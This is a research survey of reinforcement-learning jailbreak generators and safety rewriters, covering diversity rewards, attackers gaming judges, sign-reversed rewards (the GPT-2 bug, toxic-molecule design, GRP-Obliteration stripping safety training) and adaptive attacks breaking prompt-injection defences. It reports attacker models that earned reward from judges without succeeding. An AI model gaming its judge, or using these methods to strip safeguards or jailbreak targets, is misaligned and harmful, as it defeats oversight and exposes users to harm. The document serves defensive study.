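Measuring diversity is hard because the usual similarity scores mostly reflect the topic of an attack. Song and colleagues found that prompts with the same request but different strategies had an average similarity of 0.65, compared with only 0.35 for prompts with different requests but the same strategy. An attacker that reuses one template for every request can therefore score as quite diverse. Beutel and colleagues saw this with an earlier method that rewards novelty, whose attacks scored as fairly diverse but looked much the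 same to a human reader.

Both papers remove the part of each attack's numerical representation that reflects the request, then reward differences in what remains. CoFiBreak also rewards strategies that are rare among the current attempts. It gives these rewards only to attacks that are already effective enough, so the attacker gains nothing from original attacks that don't work. On a standard set of harmful requests, the resulting attacker succeeded at least once in ten tries on 98.8% of requests against Llama 3.1 8B, the model it had trained against, and on 71% against Claude Opus 4.6, which wasn't used in its training. Its diversity score was about twice that of the rival method with comparable success.

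### Drift to an easier goal

An attacker can also learn to elicit unsafe answers that don't meet its assigned goal. In their jailbreak experiments, Beutel and colleagues averaged two measures of success: a general moderation score for how unsafe the answer was, and a yes-or-no check on the specific goal, such as whether the answer explained a particular crime. Their attackers mostly learned to raise only the first. Attacks succeeded 79% to 89% of the time by the general measure, but by the specific measure the rate was 15% for the attacker that made single attempts and 3% for those that made several.

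Averaging the two measures allows this drift, as it did for Wang and colleagues' safety rewriter, because an attacker that satisfies only the easier measure still gets half the reward. Beutel and colleagues mention multiplying the measures as an alternative, but this would make rewards rarer early in training. The drift didn't appear in their prompt injection experiments, where the specific question was the only measure of success. Success rates were lower there, at 35% for the full method, but they counted only attacks that achieved the assigned goal.

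### Fooling the judge

Sometimes the judge rewards an attacker that hasn't succeeded. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) saw this in early experiments at NVIDIA, which they describe in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. They rewarded an attacker for getting malware, but their detector only checked whether the answer contained code. The attacker learned to ask for an unspecified script, which often got harmless code and the full reward.

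*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar shortcut. Liu and colleagues, at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, trained an attacker to get a given piece of personal data, such as a phone number, past a detector. The attacker could appear to succeed by leaving the data out or changing a digit. The detector would then correctly fail to find the original number, but a poorly designed reward would count this as a success. They therefore give no credit unless the exact data is present.

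In other tests they used a large language model, Opus 4.8, as the judge. They picked out 274 supposed successes in which the judge's explanation suggested that it might have credited the wrong behaviour. One author checked them by hand and found that every attack had failed to achieve its goal. Because they chose suspicious cases, this doesn't show how common such errors are or that the attacker had learned to cause them. But training on these rewards would make the failed attacks more common.

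Replacing the judge is difficult. Liu and colleagues trained a small model on Opus's verdicts, and it matched those verdicts 92% of the time, but it may also have learned Opus's mistakes. A specialised model called Jev rejected 223 of the 274 false successes. However, in a broader comparison it accepted only about two thirds of the successes that Opus had counted, and nobody knows how many of those were real.

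Human checking also gets harder as the stakes rise. OpenAI noted in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) that people need more expertise to judge the answers of more capable models. Padmakumar and colleagues found that some targets refused the exact request for malware but supplied related code, and they thought only a security expert could say how dangerous that code was.

### Jailbreak-R1

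To get around the lack of feedback from a target that refuses everything, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-R1*, make the task harder in stages:

1. The attacker learns by imitation from existing jailbreaks, and learns to plan each attack before writing it.
2. It practises without a target. The reward is for keeping the intent of the request and for differing from other attempts at the same request. An attempt that loses the intent gets no diversity reward.
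3. It trains against copies of the target whose safety training Guo and colleagues have partly undone, starting with the weakest. The reward is now for success and diversity.

When they skipped the weakened copies and trained against the intact target, rewards were too rare to rise steadily.

Jailbreak-R1 had an average attack success rate of about 65% across eight target models, compared with 52% for the best rival method. The rate ranged from 36% on Claude 3.5 to 89.5% on Vicuna-7B. These models are old as of late 2026. Guo and colleagues say that safety classifiers can easily detect the attacks, so the results don't carry over to products that screen their inputs.

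A version that skipped the imitation stage averaged about 56%, and its attacks were less varied on every target. Much of Jailbreak-R1's variety therefore seems to come from the examples it imitated. Guo and colleagues report that the later stages tended to raise success and lower diversity, even though both stages rewarded diversity. The reward may still have slowed the decline.

Extra training against one target model helped the attacker against only some of the others. After more training against Llama 2, it did 3.8% better on that model and also improved on Qwen2.5 and Vicuna, but did 4.3% worse on Llama 3. The models evidently share only some weaknesses.

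### A general-purpose attacker

Many attackers learn from a safety classifier, so they learn to elicit only the kinds of harm it detects. Padmakumar and colleagues wanted an attacker that could pursue any goal described in plain language. For each goal, a large model writes specific examples, suggestions for disguising the request and a list of yes-or-no questions for the judge. The attacker is Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Unlike OpenAI's attackers, it had been through safety training, which could have made it refuse to write attacks, but it still learned to write them.

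On the training goals, the attacker's average success rate rose from 34% before training to 85% after. On new goals, its rate rose from 21% to 29%, and a version trained against a different target reached 38%. The training goals mostly involved offensive text, while the new ones mostly involved code, such as malware or programs that rely on software packages that don't exist. Some of what the attacker learned therefore transferred, but most of the improvement was limited to the kinds of goals it had trained on. On some new goals, success peaked early in training and then fell while success on the training goals was still rising.

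The evaluation on new goals used detectors that had played no part in training, which makes it less likely that the attacker had only learned to score well with its training judge. But the detectors were crude and missed malware in some programming languages. For some goals, there was also goal drift in the automatically written instructions, before the attacker wrote anything. Both the trained and untrained models scored zero on these goals because they were pursuing something the detectors didn't test for.

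On average, the best trained versions' successful attacks were slightly less varied than the untrained model's. This loss of variety was much smaller than the near-total collapse that Beutel and colleagues saw with plain reinforcement learning, probably because each input already came with its own example and suggested disguise. Among the trained versions, the more successful ones also tended to produce more varied attacks.

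Padmakumar and colleagues then tried adding a diversity reward. In one configuration, it made attacks more varied and more successful on new goals, but slightly less successful on the goals used in training. In their previous best configuration, training collapsed and the attacker became nearly useless, for reasons they couldn't identify. CoFiBreak shows that a diversity reward can work well, but supplying varied goals and examples from the start seems a more reliable way to get varied attacks.

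## Is one the other with the sign of the reward changed?

Changing the sign of the harm term in a typical safety rewriter's reward gives something close to a jailbreak generator's reward, as long as the other signs stay the same. Researchers have made similar sign changes in real training runs, once by accident, and the models learned what their developers had meant to discourage. But most of those runs reversed a model's own training, and none turned a safety rewriter into a jailbreak generator.

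### The two objectives side by side

Let *x* be the original input and *y* the target's answer to the rewrite. Let *h* be the judge's harm score for that answer, and *m* a score for how well the answer serves the original request. Leaving out the weights on each term, training a safety rewriter means maximising the average of

*m*(*x*, *y*) − *h*(*x*, *y*) − *β* · KL(*π* ‖ *π*ref)

and training a jailbreak generator means maximising the average of

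*m*(*x*, *y*) + *h*(*x*, *y*) + *d* − *β* · KL(*π* ‖ *π*ref)

where *d* is a reward for diversity. Real designs vary, and some multiply terms instead of adding them, but most have these parts.

| Part of the objective | Safety rewriter | Jailbreak generator | Effect of switching sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's harm score | Subtracted | Added | Changes sign |
| Relevance to the original request | Added | Added | Stays |
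| KL penalty | Subtracted | Subtracted | Stays |
| Harmless messages in the training data | Essential | Usually absent | Defender only |
| Diversity | Absent | Often added | Attacker only |

Relevance keeps its sign because both sides need an answer to the user's original question, and the KL penalty keeps its sign because both need readable text. The penalty also keeps the policy close to the kind of text the judge can score accurately, which matters just as much to an attacker.

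Harmless messages don't appear in either formula because they affect which messages the average is taken over. A defender has to include them, since most users are honest. An attacker can train on forbidden requests alone and would be worse off keeping the defender's data, because reversing the harm term would reward the model for turning an ordinary question about baking into one that gets a harmful answer.

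A safety rewriter's objective doesn't reward diversity, because one good rewrite of a message is enough. If an attacker copies that objective and changes only the harm term, nothing in it prevents the generator from collapsing onto a single style of attack.

### Which signs to change

The reward that Wang and colleagues used for their safety rewriter is half quality and half the probability that the answer is safe. Reversing the safety half gives ½*R*q − ½*R*s. The probability that the answer is unsafe is 1 − *R*s, so this is the same as

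½ · *R*q + ½ · (1 − *R*s) − ½

The final ½ makes no difference because training only compares rewrites with one another. The rest of the reward is half quality and half harm, much like ANCHOR's mixture of intent and non-refusal.

Which terms change sign matters a lot. The table below uses invented scores, from 0 to 1, for four answers a target might give to a forbidden request. As above, the reversed columns leave out constants.

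| Target's answer | Quality | Safety | Original reward | Safety reversed | Quality and safety reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed forbidden help | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Safe, useful alternative | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Refusal | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Off-topic abuse | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Under the original reward, the safe alternative scores highest. If only safety is reversed, the forbidden help scores highest, which is what an attacker wants. If quality is reversed as well, off-topic abuse scores highest, which is no use to anyone.

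When the terms are added, reversing only safety still gives off-topic abuse a higher reward than the safe alternative, which is the usual weakness of adding them. When they are multiplied, as in OpenAI's reward for GPT-5, replacing the safety score with 1 minus that score would give the forbidden help 0.81 and the abuse only 0.09, so a more carefully designed defensive reward also produces a more carefully designed offensive one. Putting a minus sign in front of the whole product would not work, because the highest possible reward would then be zero, and a completely useless answer would earn it.

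The rewriter that Kaneko and colleagues built has separate rewards for harmless and harmful inputs, so its purpose can be reversed by changing labels instead of the sign of the reward. If a harmful request is labelled harmless and the forbidden help is labelled the "good" answer, the reward for harmless inputs becomes an attacker's reward.

Reversing only the safety term can leave some reward for safety in place, because the quality term may also penalize harmful answers. Quality scores usually come from models trained on human preferences, and people tend to mark such answers down.

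### A worked example

A small example shows what happens to the policy when the harm term changes sign. Suppose a model can rewrite a message in only three ways, A, B and C. The reference model produces these with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The target's answers to these have harm scores of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 and are equally relevant, and the KL weight *β* is 0.25.

With a KL penalty, the best possible policy has a known form, which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, use to check their training:

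*π*(rewrite) ∝ *π*ref(rewrite) · exp(*R* / *β*)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one rewrite to another can't raise the total, so *R* − *β* · log(*π*/*π*ref) must be the same for every rewrite. Solving for *π* gives the formula.

For the safety rewriter, the reward is minus the harm score. Multiplying C's probability of 0.1 by exp(−0.9/0.25), or about 0.027, leaves 0.0027. A's becomes 0.6 × 0.670, or 0.402, and B's stays at 0.3. Dividing each by their sum, 0.705, gives the safe policy. For the jailbreak generator, the reward is the harm score, which multiplies C's probability by about 36.6 before normalization.

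| Rewrite | Harm score | Reference model | Safe policy | Reversed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.600 | 0.571 | 0.184 |
| B | 0 | 0.300 | 0.426 | 0.062 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.004 | 0.754 |

The safe policy almost never produces C, and the reversed policy produces it three times out of four. But the reversed policy changed much more from the reference model. The average harm score is 0.15 under the reference model, 0.06 under the safe policy and 0.70 under the reversed one, and the reversed policy's KL divergence from the reference model is about eleven times the safe policy's. The safety rewriter changed less because the reference model was already mostly harmless.

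The reversed policy can also be calculated without the harm scores. The safe policy equals *π*ref · exp(−*h*/*β*), divided by a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this shows that exp(*h*/*β*) is proportional to *π*ref/*π*safe. The reversed policy is proportional to *π*ref · exp(*h*/*β*), so

*π*reversed ∝ *π*ref² / *π*safe

With the numbers above, this gives 0.36/0.571 = 0.631 for A, 0.09/0.426 = 0.211 for B and, before rounding the safe policy, 0.01/0.00388 = 2.58 for C. Scaled to add up to 1, they are 0.184, 0.062 and 0.754 again. (Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Emulated Disalignment*, derive a more general version for a chatbot and its safety-trained counterpart.)

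The safe policy contains the harm scores in another form. If it produces a rewrite much less often than the reference model does, the judge must have scored that rewrite as harmful. Someone who knew the exact probabilities of both models could, in theory, calculate the attacker's probabilities without a judge or further training.

This result depends on several assumptions:

- Training reached the exact optimum.
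- Both policies handle the same inputs, with the same target, judge and KL weight.
- The attacker knows the reference model.
- Harm is the only part of the reward that differs between rewrites.

The last assumption matters because dividing by the safe policy reverses everything that policy learned from the reward, including its preference for relevance. If the three rewrites had differed in relevance, the formula would have favoured the less relevant ones, as in the last column of the earlier table. An attacker who wants to keep the relevance term has to know it separately and put it back.

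Real training also falls short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues tested this on a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They used a reward they knew exactly, which let them estimate the best possible result. After 2 million training samples, there was still a significant gap between the trained model and the optimum, though more training largely closed it. Even a small gap can matter here because the formula divides by very small numbers. If the safety rewriter in the example produced C with a probability of 0.008 instead of 0.004, the formula would give C a probability of about 0.60 in the reversed policy instead of 0.75.

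The starting point matters as well. Suppose someone takes the finished safety rewriter, treats it as the new reference model and trains it to seek harm with the same KL weight. The two exponentials cancel, and the result is the original reference model, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. To reach the reversed policy from the safety rewriter, the push towards harm has to be twice as strong relative to the penalty. It would be simpler to train from the original model, if it is public.

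### Reversing every term

If the KL penalty changes sign too, it becomes a bonus for moving away from the reference model. The best policy then always picks the same rewrite, and its total reward is that rewrite's harm score plus 0.25 · ln(1/*π*ref). For C, this is 0.9 + 0.58 = 1.48.

A fourth rewrite, D, is a random string of characters that the reference model would produce one time in a billion. It gets a harmless reply, so its harm score is 0, but its bonus is 5.18. D easily beats C, and an even less likely string would beat D. A language model can produce an enormous number of unlikely strings, so a policy trained this way ends up writing nonsense.

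Removing the KL penalty altogether can have a similar effect, even when the reward has the right sign. When Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 without the penalty and rewarded positive-sounding text, the model wrote ungrammatical strings of repeated cheerful words. The penalty therefore helps make a reversed model dangerous by keeping its output coherent enough to use.

### The GPT-2 sign error

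In 2019, a code change at OpenAI accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. Human labellers chose the best of four continuations, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and PPO trained GPT-2 to score well on that model.

Ziegler and colleagues describe a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. They say this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model kept writing natural English while optimising for the lowest possible ratings. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) calls the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when continuing innocent passages. The researchers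 were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

It seems odd that reversing both signs kept the text readable, when the calculation above says that it should produce nonsense. The pseudonymous video maker Writer, in *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, suggests an explanation. The code may have reversed the penalty on its own, and then reversed the total of reward and penalty. With *r* as the reward, the objective would have changed like this:

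1. The intended objective was *r* − *β* · KL.
2. Reversing the penalty made it *r* + *β* · KL.
3. Reversing the total made it −*r* − *β* · KL.

The penalty changed sign twice, which left it unchanged, while the reward changed sign once. This is a reconstruction, since OpenAI never published the exact details, but it fits the account well. A simpler bug that reversed only the total would have produced gibberish, because −*r* + *β* · KL rewards the model for moving away from natural text.

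If the reconstruction is right, the bug made the same change that turns the safe policy in the example into the reversed one. The starting model, labellers and training method stayed the same, and changing only the signs was enough to produce a fluent model with the opposite goal.

But the resulting model would have made a poor attacker. Ziegler and colleagues had no separate score for relevance and relied on the KL penalty to keep continuations on topic, but the penalty only kept them grammatical. The model learned to produce one kind of text that people rated very badly, whatever the prompt, whereas a jailbreak generator has to get an answer to a particular request. GPT-2 also didn't have to get past a second model that could refuse, because the reward model scored GPT-2's own text.

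### An inverted toxicity score

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, deliberately reversed a reward after the organisers of a Swiss arms-control conference asked it to give a talk on how AI for drug discovery could be misused. The company had a model that designs new molecules, guided by predictions of how each would behave. Ekins explains in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the model normally gets a reward for predicted activity against a chosen biological target and a penalty for predicted toxicity. For the talk, the company's researchers turned the toxicity penalty into a reward and left the activity reward as it was.

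Within hours, the model proposed many molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, some of them known chemical weapons. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) notes that nobody made any of them.

This has the same structure as a safety rewriter's reward. Toxicity corresponds to the harm score, and activity corresponds to relevance, because it keeps the search on its assigned task. The researchers reversed only the toxicity term, so the search focused on harmful molecules instead of collecting useless ones. They also chose prediction models to suit the exercise, so the sign wasn't quite the only change.

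*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of computational drug design, says such methods work the same way whichever sign the objective has. It adds that the demonstration showed how easily someone could redirect the search, but not that the new molecules were as toxic as predicted. A search for the highest predicted toxicity will tend to find the predictor's mistakes as well as real poisons, much as a jailbreak generator can learn to exploit errors in its judge.

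The comparison with rewriters is also weaker because changing the sign of the reward can make the search much harder for a jailbreak generator. Its score depends on the response of a target model that developers have trained to refuse, whereas a molecule's score comes directly from the predictor, with no trained refusal to overcome.

### Reversing a model's safety training

In *GRP-Obliteration* (February 2026), Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft reversed the safety training of 15 open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They used GRPO, an algorithm that compares several outputs for the same input. According to a Microsoft blog post, developers commonly use GRPO to make models better behaved, but can push them the opposite way with a different reward.

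A judge scores each answer for how directly it addresses the request, how harmful it is and how detailed it is. The reward is

½ · (directness) · (harm + detail)

scaled to between 0 and 1. The KL penalty keeps its usual sign and holds the model near its original, safety-trained self. The objective thus follows the pattern of the earlier table, with harm rewarded, relevance kept and the penalty kept.

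Russinovich and colleagues adapted this reward from SEMA, a method for training a model to attack other models over several turns of conversation. CoFiBreak's reward for its attacker has the same form. So a reward designed for a jailbreak generator also worked, with some changes, for removing a target's own refusals. Russinovich and colleagues didn't get it by reversing the rewards that the targets' developers had used.

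The main measure multiplies attack success by the share of the model's normal ability that survives, so a method can't score well by breaking the model. GRP-Obliteration averaged 81%, compared with 69% and 58% for two earlier methods that suppress refusals by editing a model's internals. The 58% covers fewer models because that method's code didn't support all of them. A version of GRP-Obliteration trained on a single request, with no example of an answer, still averaged 79%. The request was fairly mild, but the effects spread well beyond its subject. On one benchmark with 44 categories of harm, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B went from complying with 13% of requests to 93%.

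One request can hardly have taught a model dozens of kinds of harmful skill, so the models must have had those abilities already, with safety training holding them back. Russinovich and colleagues suggest a similar reason why the method worked less well on an image generator. Training it on sexual prompts raised the share of harmful images for other sexual prompts from 56% to nearly 90%, but had smaller and less consistent effects on violent and disturbing images. They think the model may never have properly learned to produce some of those images, so removing its restraint wasn't enough.

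A jailbreak generator is more like the image model in this respect. It has to learn to find wordings that get past a target's refusals, and removing its own reluctance to write attacks doesn't teach it how.

The reversal also didn't exactly undo the earlier training. Russinovich and colleagues looked for the internal patterns associated with refusal in Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, before and after the reversal. Suppressing the original patterns cut refusals from 100% to 29%, while suppressing the patterns found after the reversal cut them only to 62%. The two sets overlapped but were not the same. In another Google model, Gemma 3 12B, the reversal lowered the average harm rating the model gave to 100 requests from 8.0 to 6.0, on a scale from 0 to 9. The reversed reward had changed the model's assessment of harm as well as its willingness to help, although the reward didn't target that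 assessment.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this before Russinovich and colleagues. In *HarmRLVR*, they used GRPO with a harm reward on five open models and reached an average attack success rate of 96%, though they removed the KL penalty because it pulled the models back towards safe behaviour. They also found that reversing the reward again, by using the same kind of method for safety training, could not restore the models.

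Both experiments retrained the model that answers the user, and neither involved an input rewriter. Retraining that model requires access to its weights, and afterwards requests didn't need to be disguised because the model no longer refused them. The experiments are strong evidence that the same algorithm can train for safety or for harm, depending on the reward, but much weaker evidence that a good safety rewriter would make a good jailbreak generator after retraining.

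### Rewriting answers in both directions

*D-Judge* comes closest to directly testing a reversed reward on a rewriter. This defence rewords a target's answers to mislead an attacker's judge. Its developers trained the usual version to make answers look more harmful without changing their meaning, and a reversed version to make them look less harmful.

Changing direction was easy because of how the training data was built. For each of about 18,000 answers, a language model wrote five rewordings meant to look more harmful and five meant to look less harmful. Llama Guard scored them all, and another model checked that the meaning was unchanged. This produced pairs of texts with the same meaning and different harm scores. Training on a pair in one order teaches a rewriter to raise the score, and reversing the order teaches it to lower the score. Preserving the meaning is a requirement in both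 directions, as relevance is for input rewriters.

The reversed version of D-Judge still made attacks succeed less often than they did with no defence. It should have helped attackers if one tool were simply the other with the sign changed. The test used X-Teaming, an attack program that plans a conversation and revises its prompts according to a judge's scores, with GPT-4o as the target. X-Teaming succeeded 73.0% of the time with no defence, 17.0% against the usual version and 34.8% against the reversed version.

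Both versions work because errors in either direction mislead X-Teaming, so the direction of the error matters less to the defender than its size. Scores that are too high make X-Teaming pursue prompts that have achieved little, while scores that are too low make it abandon or keep revising prompts that were working.

High scores have an extra advantage because an attack program usually stops when the judge awards the top score, so an answer that only looks harmful can make it stop too early. In tests by D-Judge's developers, making X-Teaming continue after a top score raised its success rate against the usual version from 17.0% to 30.8%. That is close to the 34.8% for the reversed version, so early stopping probably explains most of the difference between the two versions.

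These success rates are based on the target's original answers, before D-Judge reworded them. This was the right way to count, since the reworded answers would have misled a judge just as they misled the attacker. The experiment therefore measured how well X-Teaming could search with bad feedback, not whether either rewriter made anything more or less harmful. Neither should have, because both were designed to preserve the meaning of the answers. In D-Judge's training, the harm score measures how harmful an answer looks to a judge, whereas in an input rewriter's reward it measures how harmful the answer is that the target has actually been persuaded to give. Changing the score's sign in the input rewriter's reward therefore changes which answers the rewriter is trained to elicit.

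The reversed D-Judge could still help an attacker who controlled it. Many systems check a model's answers with a classifier such as Llama Guard before showing them to the user. A rewriter that makes a harmful answer look harmless, while keeping all its content, might get that answer past the check. The X-Teaming experiment doesn't show how often this would work, because the attacker there had no control over the rewriter and gained nothing from the lower scores.

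## Where does the symmetry break?

A jailbreak generator and a safety rewriter can share an algorithm and most of a reward, but the people who use them have very different jobs, and neither reward accounts for the differences. An attacker needs only one success, while a defender has to handle every message, and most messages come from honest users. The defender also usually has to choose a design before the attacker starts looking for its weaknesses. But whoever hosts the target model controls its weights, the user accounts and the logs, and can change the defence after release.

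### One success is enough

Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak succeeds 2% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 87% of the time. To keep the attacker's chance over 100 attempts below 10%, the defender would have to cut each attempt's success rate to about 0.1%.

Real attempts aren't independent, which can help the attacker or the defender. At the extreme, a jailbreak might always work on 2% of requests and never on the rest. The average success rate would still be 2%, but 100 attempts at one request would do no better than one. Similar attempts also tend to fail together. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), which models attackers who simply keep trying, treats new wordings of a request separately from repeated answers to the same wording. But an attacker who learns from each refusal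 improves over time and may succeed more than 87% of the time.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows how unevenly successful attacks can be spread across testers and models. Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to break AI models' safeguards. In its November 2026 contest, testers made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. If each attempt had independently had that chance of success, 94% of people who tried 100 times would have succeeded at least once. But only 1,179 of the 4,508 testers ever succeeded, although testers averaged more than 1,200 attempts each. Some probably made far fewer, but skill and the choice of target must matter too. Success rates ranged from 0.3% on the hardest model to 11.4% on the easiest.

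Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless answers, 100 independent failed attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. In a human audit for *Escaping Alignment*, only 14% of a small Qwen model's answers that one judge model had counted as jailbreaks were harmful. A high success rate after many attempts is therefore weak evidence unless someone has checked the answers.

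### The cost of harmless traffic

Suppose a model receives a million queries, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. If a rewriter spoils the answers to 1% of the other 999,000, it damages 9,990 answers. It prevents fewer than 1,000 harmful ones, because the target would have refused many of the harmful requests anyway and the rewriter won't stop all the others.

Whether it is worth making harmless answers worse to block a harmful request depends on the harm. Making ten answers about cooking worse may be justified if it blocks one request about nerve agents, but not if it blocks one rude joke. The attacker doesn't face this trade-off. If a jailbreak generator ruins 99 requests out of 100, its user has lost only some time and the price of the queries.

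Anthropic ran into this problem with its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for help with weapons of mass destruction. According to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an earlier version refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which made it hard to use in practice. The new version flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial.

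Screening in two stages produced much of the saving in compute. A classifier that uses little compute checks every conversation and sends only the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more. In an intermediate design, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. A safety rewriter could work the same way and leave most messages untouched, much as IntentionReasoner does when its operator rewrites only borderline queries. But a well-disguised attack may look ordinary enough to pass the first check.

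### Who moves second?

Researchers often test a new defence on attacks that already existed before they built it. Real attackers can study the defence first. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested how much difference this makes. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences of four types:

- **Prompting:** Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside material. RPO (Robust Prompt Optimization) adds text that an algorithm has optimised to prevent harmful answers.
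- **Training:** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the target on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering:** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate model to detect attacks.
- **Secret knowledge:** Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check whose details the attacker isn't supposed to know.

Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence with the method they thought most likely to work: gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, an automated search in which a language model keeps revising earlier attempts, or human testers. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

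The table shows the prompt injection results for agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a template supplied with the benchmark, and the adaptive attack is the automated search. Utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed. The last column covers only the cases where the search succeeded.

| Defence | Utility | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Median queries to first success |
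|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

MELON and PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but the adaptive search got past them most of the time. PIGuard was the most effective defence, but it nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent could complete. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked even without a defence, so testing with it couldn't reveal whether any of the defences helped. The adaptive search succeeded 47% to 81% of the time on that model, depending on the defence.

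The other defences did no better. Adaptive search raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign from 2% to 96%. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and always got past Data Sentinel's check.

RPO is the defence in the study most similar to a safety rewriter. It changes the prompt and leaves the target model unchanged, and its developers optimised it against known attacks. A gradient-based attack beat it 96% of the time, and a jailbreak generator trained with GRPO did so 98% of the time. The generator had access to the defended model's answers, and Nasr and colleagues had given it the methods section of the paper describing RPO.

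A rewriter might do better than RPO, because RPO adds the same text to every prompt, while a rewriter writes new text for each message and can destroy wording that an attack depends on. But an attacker who practises against the rewriter and target together can treat them as one system, and the original wording doesn't have to survive as long as the target gives the forbidden answer. Nasr and colleagues didn't test a learned rewriter. Until someone does, low attack success rates in papers on rewriters deserve some of the same doubt as the original results for these 12 defences.

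#### Human testers

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People beat all 40 challenges. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of them, using up to 800 queries per scenario.

This comparison favours the humans because it sets a large group against a single run of the search. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

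The contest also shows why success per attempt can be a poor measure of a defence. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target, 29% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 44% succeeded with Spotlighting. Spotlighting may have made the model easier to attack, but participants may also have reused tricks that worked in the undefended version.

#### How to test a defence

Nasr and colleagues conclude that small, fixed test sets are misleading, because real attackers will try things that aren't in them. They recommend adaptive automated attacks, but don't think surviving one proves that a defence is secure, since an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". They also want human testers to know how the defence works, and they ask researchers to try to break their own defences and make it easy for others to try.

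Automated judges need checking too. In one experiment, the trained attacker learned to repeat a string many times, which raised its score without showing a real weakness in the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked successful attacks by hand.

Their results don't show what resources a real attack would need, because they gave attackers plenty of computing power to test whether each defence could be broken at all. They also left out agents that plan all their actions before reading any outside material. Injected text can't change such a plan, so most of the attacks would certainly have failed, but this design suits only some tasks. They still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

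### What the defender controls

A company that hosts its own model can make an attacker's search slower and easier to notice, and it can fix the weaknesses it finds. Laboratory tests largely leave out these advantages.

Keeping the weights private prevents attackers from calculating gradients or removing the model's safety training. Davies reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. But attackers can still practise on other models. A guest on CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a September 2026 podcast, described jailbreaks found on small open models that also worked on frontier systems.

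#### Query limits and account bans

Query limits do little to help a weak defence, because the successful searches in the table above typically needed 13 to 46 queries, no more than an ordinary user might send in an afternoon. Stronger filters make these limits more useful by forcing the attacker to send more queries.

Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, beat leading filters from Anthropic and OpenAI after spending a few hundred dollars on queries. The work took months of development and 660,000 to 800,000 queries per system, sent from accounts exempt from bans. A filter that examines each message separately might never recognise such an attack, but a monitor that looks for patterns across messages has hundreds of thousands of chances to notice it, and the company can then close the account. Attackers can spread their queries over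 several accounts, but this takes more work and gives the company more activity to connect.

Developers already do this kind of monitoring. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, November 2026) reports that OpenAI monitors its models across most internal and external uses. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, all blocked by Anthropic, of scientists using Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons.

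A ban protects only the company that imposes it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that attackers will probably try several models, so they may find a weak one before anybody catches them.

#### Several layers

Several layers of defence give the defender repeated chances to catch each attack. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks, and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. But their mistakes usually aren't independent, because a wording that gets past one classifier may well get past another. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined.

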